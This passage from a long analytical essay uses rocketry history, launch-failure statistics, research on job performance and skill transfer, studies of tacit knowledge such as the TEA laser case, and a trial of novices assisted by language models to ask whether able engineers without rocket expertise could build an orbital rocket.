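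Students at the University of Southern California had much more to read. Their Rocket Propulsion Laboratory wanted to be the first student group to send a rocket above 100 kilometres, a common definition of the edge of space. Its first two attempts, Traveler I in 2013 and Traveler II in 2014, failed soon after launch. Traveler III flew in 2018, but without working recording equipment, so the students could not show how high it had gone. In April 2019, Traveler IV reached an estimated 104 kilometres, and the group calculated a probability of about 90% that it had passed 100 kilometres.

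This group falls between the study version and the open version. Its members were students, many of them in aerospace engineering, and they could ask questions of their professors and of former members who had gone into the industry. Unlike companies, the group lost its most experienced people to graduation every year, along with any tacit knowledge they had not passed on.

The argument is about orbital rockets, and neither group built one. Lifting one kilogram to 100 kilometres takes about one megajoule of energy. Keeping it in orbit means accelerating it to nearly 8 kilometres per second, which takes another 30 megajoules or so. An orbital rocket usually needs two or more stages that separate in flight and a guidance system that works throughout. The FAA's draft guidance says that experience with amateur rockets should not count as relevant experience for orbital ones. Still, the two groups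 show that able people can teach themselves a good deal of rocketry in five to ten years.

### The German engineers in the United States

After the Second World War, the US Army brought a team of more than a hundred German rocket engineers, led by Wernher von Braun, to Texas. They had developed the V-2, a missile that Germany fired at London and Antwerp. Concentration camp prisoners had been forced to build it. The Army moved the team to Alabama in 1950. On 31 January 1958, a rocket they had developed from their missile work launched Explorer 1, the first American satellite. The Jet Propulsion Laboratory, the Caltech group's successor, supplied the satellite and the rocket's upper stages.

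The Germans already had experience with rockets, so their success isn't evidence of how untrained engineers would do. The newcomer was the US government, which wanted large rockets, saw that the Germans knew more about building them, and hired them, as the open version allows. Two months before Explorer 1 launched, the Navy's Vanguard rocket, which von Braun's team had not designed, rose about a metre, fell back and exploded.

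The United States could probably have reached orbit without the Germans. Vanguard put a satellite up in March 1958, and the Atlas missile, developed largely by American engineers, reached orbit that December. The Soviet Union had also taken German specialists, but it kept them apart from its main design work and sent them home in the early 1950s. It was the first country to reach orbit, in 1957. Hiring experienced engineers saved time and probably prevented some explosions, but it wasn't the only way to reach orbit, at least for a country that could spend ten years and a great deal of money on training its own.

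The Germans' expertise with the V-2 came from years of work and failed launches. The first two full test launches, in the summer of 1942, failed, and the third succeeded that October. Von Braun's team had by then been building rockets for the army for about ten years. By 1945, the people the Americans hired had already made many of the mistakes that a new team would still have to make.

### The teams nobody counted

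These cases are a biased sample because groups that eventually succeed are more likely to be remembered. We know about the Caltech group because it grew into a famous laboratory, and about the Falcon 1's three failures because a success followed them. A group that worked for years and ran out of money without getting an engine to run properly usually leaves no record except an abandoned website.

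Official counts can't correct for this because, under the FAA's definitions, a flight begins at lift-off. The flight record therefore excludes rockets that explode on the pad before lift-off and companies that close before they get a rocket to the pad. Beal Aerospace, founded by a Texas banker, successfully tested a very large engine in 2000 but shut down later that year without launching an orbital rocket. It isn't among the handbook's 16 new developers.

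Nobody knows how many teams gave up before launching a rocket, so the size of this effect is unknown. If, for illustration, four teams gave up for every new developer that launched, the handbook's 16 developers would be 16 of 80 teams. The three that succeeded on their first launch would then be about 4% of all teams, instead of 19% of those that launched. Some teams that failed on their first launch would succeed later, as SpaceX did, so 4% would underestimate the rate of eventual success.

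Not all the missing teams lacked skill. Beal's founder blamed competition from projects that NASA subsidised, and other companies have closed because an investor pulled out or a customer cancelled. A fair count would leave such companies out, or at least mark them separately. But the missing teams probably also include those that understood least about what they were doing, which are the teams the rocket argument is about.

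### The Nth Country Experiment

A proper test would recruit able people from outside the field, set them to work and record the result even if they failed. The nuclear weapons laboratory at Livermore, California, ran something close to this in the 1960s to find out whether a country without secret information could design a nuclear weapon. According to the Nuclear Museum, it hired three physicists, D. A. Dobson, D. N. Pipkorn and R. W. Selden, who had recently received their doctorates and had little or no experience of nuclear physics. They had access only to unclassified material.

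The three physicists worked part-time and arrived at a workable design in about three years, according to a State Department notice quoted by the National Security Archive.

This study tested newcomers on weapons. The laboratory chose the recruits before anyone knew how they would do, so they weren't selected for having succeeded. Their success counts against the premise that able outsiders would fail at any sufficiently hard engineering problem.

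The Nth Country Experiment is weaker evidence than it seems. The laboratory judged a design on paper, and nobody built or tested it. *Weekly Document 8 Reexamining the Nth Country Experiment 1967* (2012), a blog post on the history of nuclear secrecy, objects that calling this "building" a bomb misuses the word. The post also questions how much confidence the design deserved, though it admits this is only a hunch, and suggests that the result might have been different with three more advanced physicists who had relevant experience and knew some engineering and chemistry. Three people are also a very small sample, and new doctors of physics were not far outside the field.

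In rocketry, the difference between a design and a working machine is crucial. The makers of every rocket on the FAA's list of failures believed in their design. The FAA's handbook describes a hypothetical but typical case in which an analysis based on the reliability of the parts gives a new rocket a failure probability below 0.05, while the record of new developers suggests about 0.75. If Livermore had asked three clever outsiders to design a rocket, their design might well have satisfied a panel of experts, but we still wouldn't know whether the rocket would fly.

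### Why one weak part is enough

A rocket is a hard test for newcomers because nearly everything on it has to work during the same few minutes. The economist Michael Kremer modelled such work in *The O-Ring Theory of Economic Development* (1993). The title refers to the rubber seal whose failure destroyed the Space Shuttle *Challenger* in 1986. In Kremer's model, making a product takes many tasks, and each worker's skill is a number between 0 and 1, the share of the product's value that remains after that worker's task. The output depends on all these numbers multiplied together, so one very low number greatly reduces the output, as in Armstrong's model of specialised minds.

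For a rocket, each number can stand for the probability that one subsystem works. If there are ten subsystems and they fail independently of each other, the probability that the rocket reaches orbit is:

P = q₁ × q₂ × … × q₁₀

These values are invented. In the second row, the team matches the specialists on seven of the ten subsystems, but its versions of the other three work only half the time. The remaining rows show the effect of different improvements.

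| Team | Calculation | Probability of success |
|---|---|---|
| Good at all ten subsystems | 0.97¹⁰ | 0.74 |
| Good at seven, weak at three | 0.97⁷ × 0.5³ | 0.10 |
| Perfect at seven, weak at three | 1⁷ × 0.5³ | 0.13 |
| Good at eight, weak at two | 0.97⁸ × 0.5² | 0.20 |
| Good at nine, weak at one | 0.97⁹ × 0.5 | 0.38 |

A team that is good at seven of ten subsystems loses nine rockets in ten. Becoming perfect at those seven would hardly help. Fixing one of the three weaknesses would nearly double its chance of success, and fixing all three would raise it to the level in the first row. A team of structural and electrical engineers could be in this position if it had nobody for propulsion, guidance and stage separation. If it hired two of those three specialists, it would still be more likely to fail than to succeed.

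The same arithmetic fits the FAA's record well. In the handbook's count, experienced developers succeeded in 17 of 24 first launches, which is what ten equally reliable subsystems would achieve at about 0.97 each. New developers succeeded in 3 of 16, which corresponds to about 0.85 each. Nobody measured these reliabilities, and real subsystems aren't equally good. But the comparison suggests that a moderate shortfall across the whole rocket would explain the new developers' record, even if they weren't bad at any part of the work.

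Cross and Vesely do a similar calculation with real failure rates. They imagine a two-stage rocket with five liquid-fuelled engines and two solid-fuelled boosters, and look up how often each kind of part failed on the first two flights of American rockets. None of the parts failed often. An upper-stage engine failed about 2% of the time, a first-stage engine about 1%, and the mechanism that steers an engine in one case out of 512. Combining the rates for all the parts gives the imaginary rocket a 13% chance of failing on its first flight, even though experienced developers built all the rockets in the data.

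The assumption that subsystems fail independently is the weakest part of the model. Williams, Ross and Nieberding found that the main root causes of past launch failures were human errors rather than unreliable components. A hurried schedule or bad manager can affect all ten subsystems at once. Multiplying the subsystems' chances of success may therefore give a result that is too low or too high, depending on how their failures are linked. For example, if one missing test would have exposed the faults in all three of the team's weak subsystems in the second row, so that they all worked or all failed together, the team's chance of success would be about 0.40 instead of 0.10.

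But parts that work separately can still fail in combination, and multiplying the parts' reliabilities doesn't account for this. The Falcon 1's third flight failed because the first stage hit the second shortly after they separated. According to the FAA's handbook, calculations based on subsystems have typically underestimated how often new rockets fail, partly because of human error and the ways systems depend on one another. It adds that more complicated rockets don't simply fail more often, since the Space Shuttle and the Delta II with its many boosters both had good records. Designers can also include spare capacity. The Falcon 9 has nine first-stage engines, and when one failed in flight in 2012, the others burned for longer and the main cargo still reached the International Space Station.

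In many tasks, a few weaknesses hurt a team much less than they do in building a rocket. If the ten numbers were exam marks and only the average mattered, the team with three weaknesses would score 83% against 97% for the specialists, and most people would call it competent. Writing a guidebook or running a small shop is closer to this than to building a rocket, because customers who like a shop's fish will often put up with its inconvenient opening hours. In other tasks, only the best attempt matters. A team looking for a new glue can try fifty mixtures and keep only the best one.

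An engineer who did respectably at tasks of those two kinds and badly at rockets might have brought the same abilities to all of them. Her failure would mean that she or her team fell short in at least one of the skills a rocket requires, which tells us very little about how many things she can do.

Ground testing lets a team make its first poor attempts at an engine without losing a rocket. It can ruin twenty combustion chambers on a test stand and keep only the design that works. In under three months of such testing, the Caltech group went from a burning oxygen line to a motor that ran for 44 seconds. Stage separation is harder to rehearse because it happens at high speed in very thin air, just after an engine has shut down. SpaceX's engineers had tested their engine on the ground many times, but they learned how long its leftover thrust lasted at that altitude by losing a rocket.

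## General ability and accumulated knowledge as sources of skill

People disagree about how much skill depends on lessons like the one SpaceX learned by losing its third rocket. Some think skill comes mostly from general ability, so capable people can learn nearly any trade in months. Others think it comes mostly from knowledge that earlier people built up, often by failing, and that clever people do badly without it. These views lead to different predictions about the study version of the rocket task, which allows books but no specialists.

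### The claim that six months is enough

Oliver Habryka (2026), in *There are only four skills*, defends the first view from his experience as an employer. He runs Lightcone, which operates the LessWrong forum and a conference campus. Most of his full-time staff are "generalists", who may work on the website's code one week and repair a toilet the next. He expects staff to be able to do a job before they delegate it, so he has watched many of them learn new ones.

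He concludes that smart people can learn almost anything. General intelligence explains most of the difference in how well people perform, conscientiousness comes second, and expertise matters less than either. Among people of similar intelligence and conscientiousness, he sees little difference between those with four years in an industry and those with twenty.

Some of his staff did get stuck, however, and he sorted skills into four groups according to where this happened:

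| Group | Examples |
|---|---|
| Design | Writing, laying out a web page, furnishing a room, preparing a legal defence |
| Technical | Programming, mathematical proofs, economic arguments, structural calculations |
| Management | Hiring, giving feedback, handling office politics |
| Physical | Sport, dancing, renovating a room |

He claims that anyone who is good at one task in a group can become an expert at any other task in that group within six months. Moving to a different group takes much longer. An engineer who has never managed anyone will need a year or more to become a decent manager, and a programmer with no sense of design will need as long to become decent at directing a website's visual design.

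Habryka calls the theory "galaxy-brained", and his replies to readers show that it is more modest than it first sounds. He defines an expert as roughly someone with a degree from a top university and two years of work experience. The six months he describes amount to about 1,800 hours of hard study, which would take 45 weeks at 40 hours a week. He makes exceptions for research mathematics, which is among the hardest things anyone could pick, for concert music, where performers usually train from childhood, and for physical skills, which carry over less well than others. He also accepts that nobody can catch up with experts who are much more intelligent than they are.

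Habryka thinks a good theoretical computer scientist could soon contribute to string theory but could not design a battery from scratch, because that takes design skill, which a computer science degree doesn't usually teach. Bridge engineers have practised both design and calculation, since they choose a bridge's form and work out whether it will stand. If Habryka is right, each of them could become an expert in some part of rocketry within six months.

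His evidence is what he has seen at one unusual workplace. A reader suspects that he has learned to sense what a generalist can learn in six months and now assigns only that kind of work, so he never sees the failures. Also, an employer who isn't an expert can tell that a new web page works, but may not notice what an expert would have done better.

### What the engineers replied

A mechanical engineer who commented on the post thinks Habryka underestimates experts. The engineer writes that a bright newcomer can finish a simple project in a new field with little preparation, but that experts solve problems "that a newcomer wouldn't even recognize as existing", and that few of the ways to go wrong are described in any book. The engineer grants that many professionals aren't experts, and that someone who understands the basic principles can catch the mistakes of people who have worked in a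 field for years without learning why its methods work.

Another commenter, whose first start-up made sensors, describes experts as people who know what they can ignore and which approaches can't work. An expert who immediately rejects an idea may be wrong one time in a hundred. In the other ninety-nine, a less experienced person can spend years and a lot of money learning that the expert was right. The sensor company failed after two years and a few million dollars because nobody knew to ask a certain question about what the market required.

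Intelligence doesn't easily overcome the kind of ignorance these replies describe. An engineer who knows she can't calculate the heat in a combustion chamber can look up how to do it. But if she has never heard that a burning chamber can start to vibrate and shake itself apart, she has no reason to look that up. A good textbook would warn her about vibration, but not about every fault that has destroyed an engine.

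The sensor maker adds that six months may be enough to learn to program but not to learn to design an iPhone or build a fighter jet. Six months on a farm usually produces one crop, so a beginner gets one attempt. Habryka similarly says that management takes so long to learn because managers rarely find out quickly whether they did the right thing. A programmer can run a program hundreds of times a day and see what breaks. Engineers can test a small rocket motor several times a week, but they may not launch a rocket even once in six months.

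Experience also adds up when people keep learning different things. One reader points out that twenty years contain eighty three-month periods, enough to learn eighty smaller skills, and that each skill makes the next easier to learn. A first programming language takes months to learn, but the twentieth takes hours. Habryka answers that an employer seldom needs all that breadth. Someone hiring a lawyer, for example, will want only one or two legal specialities. This is a good answer for a small organisation with varied work where mistakes do little harm, but an orbital rocket launch depends on a great many specialities within ten minutes.

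### Ability as a predictor of job performance

Psychologists have studied what predicts job performance because employers want to know whom to hire. In 1998, Frank Schmidt and John Hunter summarised 85 years of studies that compared workers' test scores with their current or later performance, usually as rated by supervisors. Scores on tests of general mental ability had a correlation of 0.51 with performance, where 0 means no relationship and 1 means a perfect one. Years of experience had a correlation of only 0.18.

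In 2022, Paul Sackett and colleagues argued that many such figures were too high. These studies can include only people who got the job. If employers hired the best scorers, those people differ less in ability than the applicants did, which makes the correlation look weaker than it is, so reviewers adjust it upwards. Sackett and colleagues found that earlier reviewers had often adjusted too much, because many of the studies tested workers whose employers had chosen them in other ways.

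| Predictor | Schmidt and Hunter | Sackett and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| General mental ability | 0.51 | 0.31 |
| Structured interview | 0.51 | 0.42 |
| Test of job knowledge | 0.48 | 0.40 |
| Conscientiousness | 0.31 | 0.19 |

Suppose an employer picks someone from the top half of applicants in ability. If scores follow a bell curve, a correlation of 0.51 gives that person about a 67% chance of also being in the top half in performance. With the newer estimate of 0.31, the chance is about 60%, compared with 50% if ability and performance were unrelated. At that correlation, ability explains only about a tenth of the variation in performance, far less than Habryka's "most".

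In newer estimates, job knowledge predicts performance somewhat better than general ability does. The two are hard to separate, since Schmidt and Hunter thought ability improves performance mainly by helping people learn what the job requires. If so, ability determines how fast people gain knowledge, and people with both do best.

Schmidt and Hunter also reported that experience helps a lot in the first five years or so and much less after that. This fits Habryka's remark that people with four years of experience perform about as well as people with twenty. It fits his figure of six months less well, because workers who are still improving in their third or fourth year had not reached their best after six months.

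The studies behind these correlations compare people who already do the job, nearly all of whom have had some training, so the correlations don't measure the difference between some knowledge and none. If a study of airline pilots found that ten years of experience hardly matters, it would not show that a passenger could land the plane. Similarly, a weak correlation with experience among rocket engineers would be little evidence of how bridge engineers would do in their place.

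### Whether rocket engineers are unusually clever

If building rockets requires exceptional general ability, rocket builders should score unusually high on tests of it. *"It's not rocket science" and "It's not brain surgery"* (2021) reports a study that tried to check this. The researchers recruited 600 aerospace engineers and 148 neurosurgeons in Europe, the United States and Canada, and gave them an online test of six aspects of thinking, including memory, attention and several kinds of problem solving. After the researchers removed incomplete and unusable data, 329 engineers and 72 neurosurgeons remained. According to the BMJ (2021), which published the study in its light-hearted Christmas issue, the comparison group was 18,257 members of the public.

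The aerospace engineers did not differ significantly from the public on any of the six measures. The neurosurgeons solved problems faster than the public, by 0.24 of a standard deviation, which would put a typical neurosurgeon ahead of about six people in ten, but they were slower at recalling things from memory, by 0.19. The engineers were better than the neurosurgeons at attention and at manipulating things in their heads (by 0.29), and the neurosurgeons were better at problems involving the meanings of words (by 0.33).

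This result, if reliable, would mean that rocket engineers differ from the public almost entirely in what they have learned. But the engineers and surgeons were volunteers who may not be typical of their professions, and people who choose to take a long intelligence test online may not be typical of the public. Finding no significant difference also doesn't prove that there is none. Engineers have to pass years of mathematics exams, which probably select for general ability to some extent. The study gives some reason to doubt that rocketry requires genius, but it didn't test whether even the engineers could do the work, and it gives no reason to think that an average person could do it without training.

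### How far one skill helps with another

Years of work on bridges might help the engineers learn rocketry. Psychologists call the effect of one skill on another "transfer." It is "near" when the skills have a lot in common, as with two programming languages, and "far" when they have little in common, as with chess and arithmetic.

Giovanni Sala and Fernand Gobet reviewed studies of far transfer, including many in which children learned chess or music and then took tests of mathematics, reading or general reasoning. On average, children who learned chess scored about a third of a standard deviation higher than the others. This advantage nearly disappeared in studies that gave the other children a new activity too, which suggests that it came mostly from the excitement of doing something new. Studies of music and memory training had the same pattern. Sala and Gobet conclude that practising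 one skill does little or nothing to improve distant ones.

In 1973, William Chase and Herbert Simon showed people a chess position for five seconds and asked them to rebuild it. A master could place about 16 pieces correctly and a beginner about 4. When the pieces were arranged at random, the master did no better than the beginner. The master's advantage came from having learned thousands of patterns that occur in real games, which are useful only in chess, and not from a better general memory.

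Far transfer differs from the ability to learn several distant skills. Someone who learned chess quickly may also learn accounting quickly because she learns most things quickly, even if the chess contributed nothing. This could explain much of what Habryka has seen. His staff may do well at new tasks because they are clever and hard-working, with little help from their earlier tasks. That would still be good news for able engineers, but their ten years of work on bridges would help them less than he supposes.

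Bridges and rockets are both structures that can bend, buckle or crack from repeated loads, and the same equations apply to both. An engineer who has tested steel joints to destruction knows how to test a rocket's tank. This is near transfer, and nobody seriously disputes that it helps. But working on bridges does not prepare an engineer to work on a rocket's engine.

Old habits can also be wrong in a new job. Bridge designers usually make a bridge much stronger than it needs to be, because extra steel costs fairly little and a collapse would be terrible. Rocket designers often allow only 25% to 40% above the highest load they expect, because every extra kilogram of structure means one less kilogram of payload. A bridge engineer who followed her normal habits would build a rocket too heavy to reach orbit. She would see this as soon as she did the calculation, so her experience with bridges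 should still save her time overall, but mainly on the structure, where her team was least likely to fail.

### Knowledge that nobody worked out alone

In *The Secret of Our Success* (2015), the anthropologist Joseph Henrich argues that humans are successful as a species because they learn from one another so well, and that individuals who have to rely on their own wits are not very impressive. His examples include several parties of European explorers who starved or fell ill in places where local people had lived for thousands of years.

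Robert Burke and William Wills, who led one of these parties, crossed Australia from south to north in 1860 and 1861. On the way back, they and their companion John King were stranded at Cooper Creek, hundreds of kilometres from the nearest settlement. The Yandruwandha people, who lived there, gave them fish and nardoo cakes, made from a fern. After relations broke down, the explorers found the plant for themselves, ground up its spore cases and ate several pounds a day. They kept getting weaker although their stomachs were full. Burke and Wills died, but King went to live with the Yandruwandha, who fed him until a rescue party arrived.

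Nardoo contains an enzyme that destroys vitamin B1. The Yandruwandha prepared it in ways that made it safer, such as mixing the flour with plenty of water, but the explorers seem to have copied only the grinding. Historians can't be certain that a lack of the vitamin killed the explorers, since they were already exhausted and short of other food. Still, an intelligent stranger couldn't have worked out what was wrong with the plant by looking at it. The Yandruwandha didn't know about vitamins either, but they had learned a method that worked from their parents.

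The case is stronger evidence that local knowledge matters than that intelligence doesn't. The three men were starving and had no time for experiments, whereas a well-fed party with a chemist might have solved the problem in a year or two. Someone had to discover how to prepare nardoo, though this may have taken many generations of small, partly accidental improvements. Henrich's explorers also faced the closed version of their task for much of the time, with no books about nardoo to consult.

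A commenter on an online forum sums up the two views in a pair of formulas:

- general intelligence = general learning algorithm + data
- general intelligence = learning algorithm + general data

The first view is that people are general because of the way they learn, which they could apply to any data. The second is that their way of learning is nothing special, and they are general because their culture supplies data about nearly everything. The commenter, who doesn't fully endorse either view, illustrates both with the Moon landings. People who hold the first view marvel that a creature that evolved in Africa could work out how to walk on the Moon. People who hold the second point out that the United States had to hire German engineers who already knew about rockets. They also think that problem-solving may be better attributed to a civilisation than to a single brain.

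Each formula needs both parts, so the examples give no reason to choose between them. Apes raised in human homes get a great deal of human data but don't learn engineering, so the learning algorithm must matter. An able child who grew up without language or teachers wouldn't learn engineering either. A reader who replied to the comment thinks Henrich goes too far but is right about at least 30% to 50% of how humans learn. Nobody has a way to measure such a percentage, and it may not mean much. If learning takes both ability and data, it can't be divided into a share from each, just as a rectangle's area can't be divided into a share from its width and a share from its height.

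The engineers have an ordinary human learning algorithm and, in the version of the example where they study first, access to everything in print about rockets. Whether that is enough to build a rocket depends on how much of what rocket builders know is not in print.

### Laboratories that tried to copy a laser

*The TEA Set* (Collins, 1974) provides the best-known evidence about this. It followed other laboratories' attempts to copy the TEA laser, a new kind of gas laser that a Canadian defence laboratory announced early in 1970 and that worked at a much higher pressure than earlier ones. The laser was not large, and someone who had already built the simpler model could build another in a few days with equipment worth between £500 and £2,000. In the summer of 1971, Collins found seven British laboratories that had built one or were trying to, and he interviewed people at each. He later visited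 the five North American laboratories from which the technique had reached Britain.

Nobody Collins spoke to had built a working laser from written sources alone, though several had tried. The laboratories that succeeded had visited a place with a working laser, telephoned its staff or hired someone who had worked there. In a later book, he added that nobody succeeded if their informant had only heard how to build the laser and had not built one himself.

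In an interview with Physics Today, *Q&A* (2021), he explained one reason for the failures. The circuit diagram contained a capacitor, a heavy part that stores electric charge. People who worked from the diagram naturally stood it on the bench and connected it to the laser by a long lead. The laser wouldn't work because the long lead had too much inductance, which opposes sudden changes in current. People who had seen a working laser built a metal frame to hold the capacitor close to the top electrode, because that was how it had looked in the other laboratory.

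Experts often didn't know which details mattered. One source laboratory supplied equations for the shape of the electrodes and gave the impression that the shape had to be very exact. A laboratory that tried to follow this advice found the machining impossible. Another filed its electrodes roughly to shape, and an American laboratory used lengths of aluminium banister rail. Both of these laboratories' lasers worked well. Collins estimates that cooperation over the electrodes could have saved one group about six months and £2,000.

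The study doesn't prove that the knowledge was impossible to write down. "Keep the capacitor lead short" is a clear sentence, and anyone can now read it. Some of the knowledge was missing from the articles because nobody had yet realised that it mattered, and some because its owners preferred to leave it out. A member of the Canadian laboratory said that an article always contains enough to prove that you have done something but "never enough to enable anyone else to do it". Knowing the reason for an omission wouldn't help a bridge engineer, but the reason affects what later articles include. Over the years, people leave less out. Collins mentions a later article on the same laser with scale drawings, photographs and part numbers, although the first laboratory to follow it began by telephoning the people who had written it.

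He also avoids saying that written sources could never be enough, because a laboratory might reinvent the device without any help. One British and one French laboratory had been no more than six months behind the Canadians with a more advanced version.

Sometimes the delay is much longer. *Tacit Knowledge, Trust, and the Q of Sapphire* (Collins, 2001) describes experiments in which physicists set a small sapphire cylinder vibrating and timed how long the vibrations took to die away. A group in Moscow reported very long times, and nobody in the West managed to repeat them for about twenty years, until the summer of 1999. Part of the skill was supporting the crystal so that the support absorbed almost no energy. A lack of tacit knowledge explains only part of the delay, but the Western researchers were professional physicists, and the apparatus was far simpler than a rocket.

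### Taking apart an engine from the 1960s

Rocket builders faced a similar problem with the F-1, the engine that powered the first stage of the Saturn V Moon rocket. The plans survive, despite the common claim that NASA lost them, but they don't contain everything the original engineers knew. The engineers of the 1960s worked under great time pressure, repeatedly testing and changing their designs. Workers then built each engine by hand, with small differences that nobody wrote down.

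In the early 2010s, engineers at NASA's Marshall Space Flight Center in Alabama wanted to learn from the F-1 engine for a new rocket. No one there had real experience with kerosene engines that large, and NASA notes that the Saturn V had last flown before most of the young engineers on the team were born. Nick Case, one of the engineers, told SpaceWar that they got out the drawings and data and also studied an F-1 that Marshall still had. The team took apart the gas generator, which drives the engine's pumps, and restored its parts. According to *Blast from the Past*, they scanned the parts to make new three-dimensional drawings and made some replacements with modern methods. In early 2013, they fired the gas generator on a test stand.

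The F-1 case is more favorable to the study version than the laser case is. The team examined an old engine and recovered details that were missing from the documents, so engineers can learn some of what a machine's makers knew by studying the machine. A bridge engineer with a real F-1 could measure how thick its walls are and see where its builders had added a weld.

She couldn't learn about most of the earlier designs that exploded by studying an engine that works, so if she changed a part to save weight, she might repeat a mistake from 1961. The Marshall engineers were also propulsion specialists who lacked experience with only one old engine, and they fired only one component of it. Outsiders would have had more to learn, and they would have needed to learn it for a whole rocket.

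### Novices alone in a laboratory

A recent biology trial comes close to a controlled version of the rocket example. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) reports a trial of 153 people with little laboratory experience, most of them undergraduates. In the summer of 2025, they worked alone in a fully equipped laboratory for up to 39 four-hour sessions. They had safety training and could try each task as often as they liked, but nobody taught them any technique. The researchers randomly assigned 76 of them to use the internet without AI and 77 to use the internet and the leading language models of the time.

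On the main measure, completing a sequence of three laboratory tasks, 4 of 77 people with language models succeeded (5.2%), compared with 5 of 76 with the internet alone (6.6%). The difference is much too small to mean anything, and with so few successes, the models could have made people far less likely to succeed or more than twice as likely. The group with language models did better at growing cells, one of the easier tasks (68.8% against 55.3%), but the difference narrowly missed the usual standard for statistical significance. This group also tended to get further with tasks it didn't finish. Both groups named YouTube as the most helpful resource, ahead of any single language model.

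The models date from mid-2025, and newer ones may help more. For the rocket argument, the low scores in both groups matter more than the difference between them. Nearly everyone had access to an enormous amount of written knowledge, yet 144 of 153 participants failed to complete the sequence, and nobody would conclude that they lacked general intelligence. The participants probably liked YouTube because videos let beginners watch someone's hands, which was as close as they could get to visiting another laboratory.

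Ability did seem to matter. Among people who used only the internet, those who scored higher on a nonverbal reasoning test were more likely to succeed at growing cells. The link was about as strong in the other group but not statistically significant there. Hong and colleagues treat this result as exploratory, and it concerns only one task.

The participants had at most 156 hours, less than a tenth of Habryka's 1,800, and they worked alone, while the engineers would work as a team. So the trial doesn't refute his claim, and many of the 144 might have succeeded with more time. But it does show that able people with good information can fail at practical work for weeks, which a written exam could not have shown.

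### What this implies for the study version

The engineers would have to learn what has been published and discover the rest, mostly through failed tests. Suppose, for illustration, that a team needs 30 months for the reading and exercises, that the books leave out 40 lessons, and that learning each missing lesson takes one failed test and a month to find the cause and rebuild.

| Team | Reading | Failed tests | Total |
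|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary engineers | 30 months | 40 months | 70 months |
| Engineers who read twice as fast | 15 months | 40 months | 55 months |
| Ordinary engineers with an old engine that teaches 10 of the lessons | 30 months | 30 months | 60 months |
| Ordinary engineers with a specialist who knows 30 of the lessons | 30 months | 10 months | 40 months |
| Engineers who read twice as fast and need half as many failed tests | 15 months | 20 months | 35 months |

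The team in the fourth row has a specialist, so it is no longer in the study version. It finishes well before the team that only reads fast. But if greater ability also halves the number of failures, as in the last row, the more able team finishes before the team with the specialist, without any help.

Much of the disagreement between Habryka and the engineers who answered him is about that second column. He expects clever people to foresee most of the trouble or find its cause quickly. They expect newcomers to run into problems they didn't know existed, however clever they are. The laser case supports the engineers' view, because good physicists failed when a lead was the wrong length, and their general ability didn't lead them to notice it. But none of the evidence measures how many failed tests an able team avoids in rocketry, and some ability surely helps. A careful engineer who has lost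 one motor to a fault will check the others for it, and one who records her tests properly will learn more from each.

The answer also depends on when the team starts. Engineers today can read detailed accident reports, watch slow-motion films of engine tests and examine rockets in museums, so they would have less to work out for themselves than the Caltech group did in the 1930s. Even with these resources, the students in California needed several years to reach the edge of space.

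Capable engineers would therefore probably fail the study version if they had only six months or a year. That failure would count very little against their general intelligence, since we have no good evidence that anyone, however able, could do it in that time. With ten years, enough money and a test stand they could risk damaging, a good team might well succeed. If it failed while similar teams succeeded, we would have some reason to think its members were slow learners, but we would first want to know whether the other teams could get advice from experienced rocket engineers.

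## Whether a competent team would find the expertise it lacks

The usual reply to the rocket argument relies on that kind of advice. The reply is that a competent team would see what it lacked and go and get it. To do this, the team has to notice that it lacks something, decide to ask for help, choose someone who can help, and use that person's advice in the design of the whole rocket. A team can do the first three and still lose the rocket by failing at the last.

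### Noticing the gap

Engineers who have never built a rocket know they lack that experience, but the gaps that matter are smaller and easier to miss. A bridge engineer will realise that she needs an engine specialist, but she may assume she can design the fuel tank herself because it is a metal structure that has to carry a load. She may not realise that the fuel will slosh inside the tank and push the rocket off course.

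People who feel knowledgeable may be especially likely to miss such gaps. In *When Knowledge Knows No Bounds*, Atir, Rosenzweig and Dunning (2015) asked people how well they knew various financial terms, some of which the researchers had made up. The more people thought they knew about finance, the more they claimed to know about the invented terms, regardless of their actual knowledge. The effect was specific to the subject, so people who thought they knew biology well overclaimed in biology. In the last experiment, people given an easy geography quiz felt more expert than those given a hard one, and then claimed to know more places that don't exist. This suggests that feeling expert helps cause the false claims.

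An engineer about to order ten tonnes of aluminium has more reason to check what she knows than someone filling in a questionnaire. Still, the result weakens the reply that a competent team would find the expertise it lacks. Ten years of building bridges that stay up can make an engineer overestimate what she knows about designing a rocket's tank, much as an easy quiz can.

In *Epistemic Trespassing*, the philosopher Ballantyne (2018) describes the same danger among real experts. An epistemic trespasser is competent in one field but passes judgement in another where she isn't. His best-known example is Linus Pauling, a Nobel laureate in chemistry who claimed that huge doses of vitamin C could treat cancer and cure colds. When medical researchers ran studies and found no such effects, Pauling accused them of fraud and careless science.

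Pauling crossed an obvious boundary, but Ballantyne thinks most trespassing is harder to spot because it concerns "hybridized" questions, which take evidence or skills from more than one field to answer. Rocket design has many such questions. For example, the right wall thickness for an oxygen tank depends on the structural loads, how the metal behaves at −183°C, and what pressure the engine needs at its inlet. The bridge engineer is an expert on the structural part, so she could easily try to answer the whole question without realizing that she needs other expertise.

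Ballantyne considers three defenses she might offer: that the other field has nothing relevant to add, that her own evidence already settles the matter, or that her skills carry over. He thinks people can seldom justify any of them. The third is the most tempting for an engineer, but she needs the relevant evidence as well as the skills. She may calculate stresses as well as any rocket designer and still never have seen the test results for welds at that temperature.

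Ballantyne also describes an experiment, first done in 1908 and repeated in 1941, that helps show how people discover such gaps. Boys shot at an underwater target that appeared to be in the wrong place because water bends light. When the experimenters changed the target's depth, the boys who had heard an explanation of this effect adjusted faster. But even a boy who knew nothing about light could see that he was missing the target. A team with a test stand gets similar feedback about its engine within days, though not about stage separation.

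Ballantyne objects to confident opinions about fields outside one's own, but he thinks it can be perfectly proper to investigate those fields. The team can also get help finding the gaps in its expertise. If it invited a retired rocket engineer, she could probably list more of them in an afternoon than the team would discover in a year.

### Deciding to ask

Teams that work together for a long time tend to ask outsiders for help less often. In 1982, Ralph Katz and Thomas Allen published a study of 50 research and development groups at one company. Groups did better as their members' average time together rose to about a year and a half, and noticeably worse by five years. The long-standing groups also talked less with people outside, and Katz and Allen connected the decline with the "not invented here" syndrome, the belief that outsiders have nothing useful to offer. A comparison between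 groups can't show that isolation caused the decline, since a company might give its least interesting projects to its longest-standing teams. But a rocket can take ten years to develop, so a team that never recruits would spend half of the project past the five-year mark.

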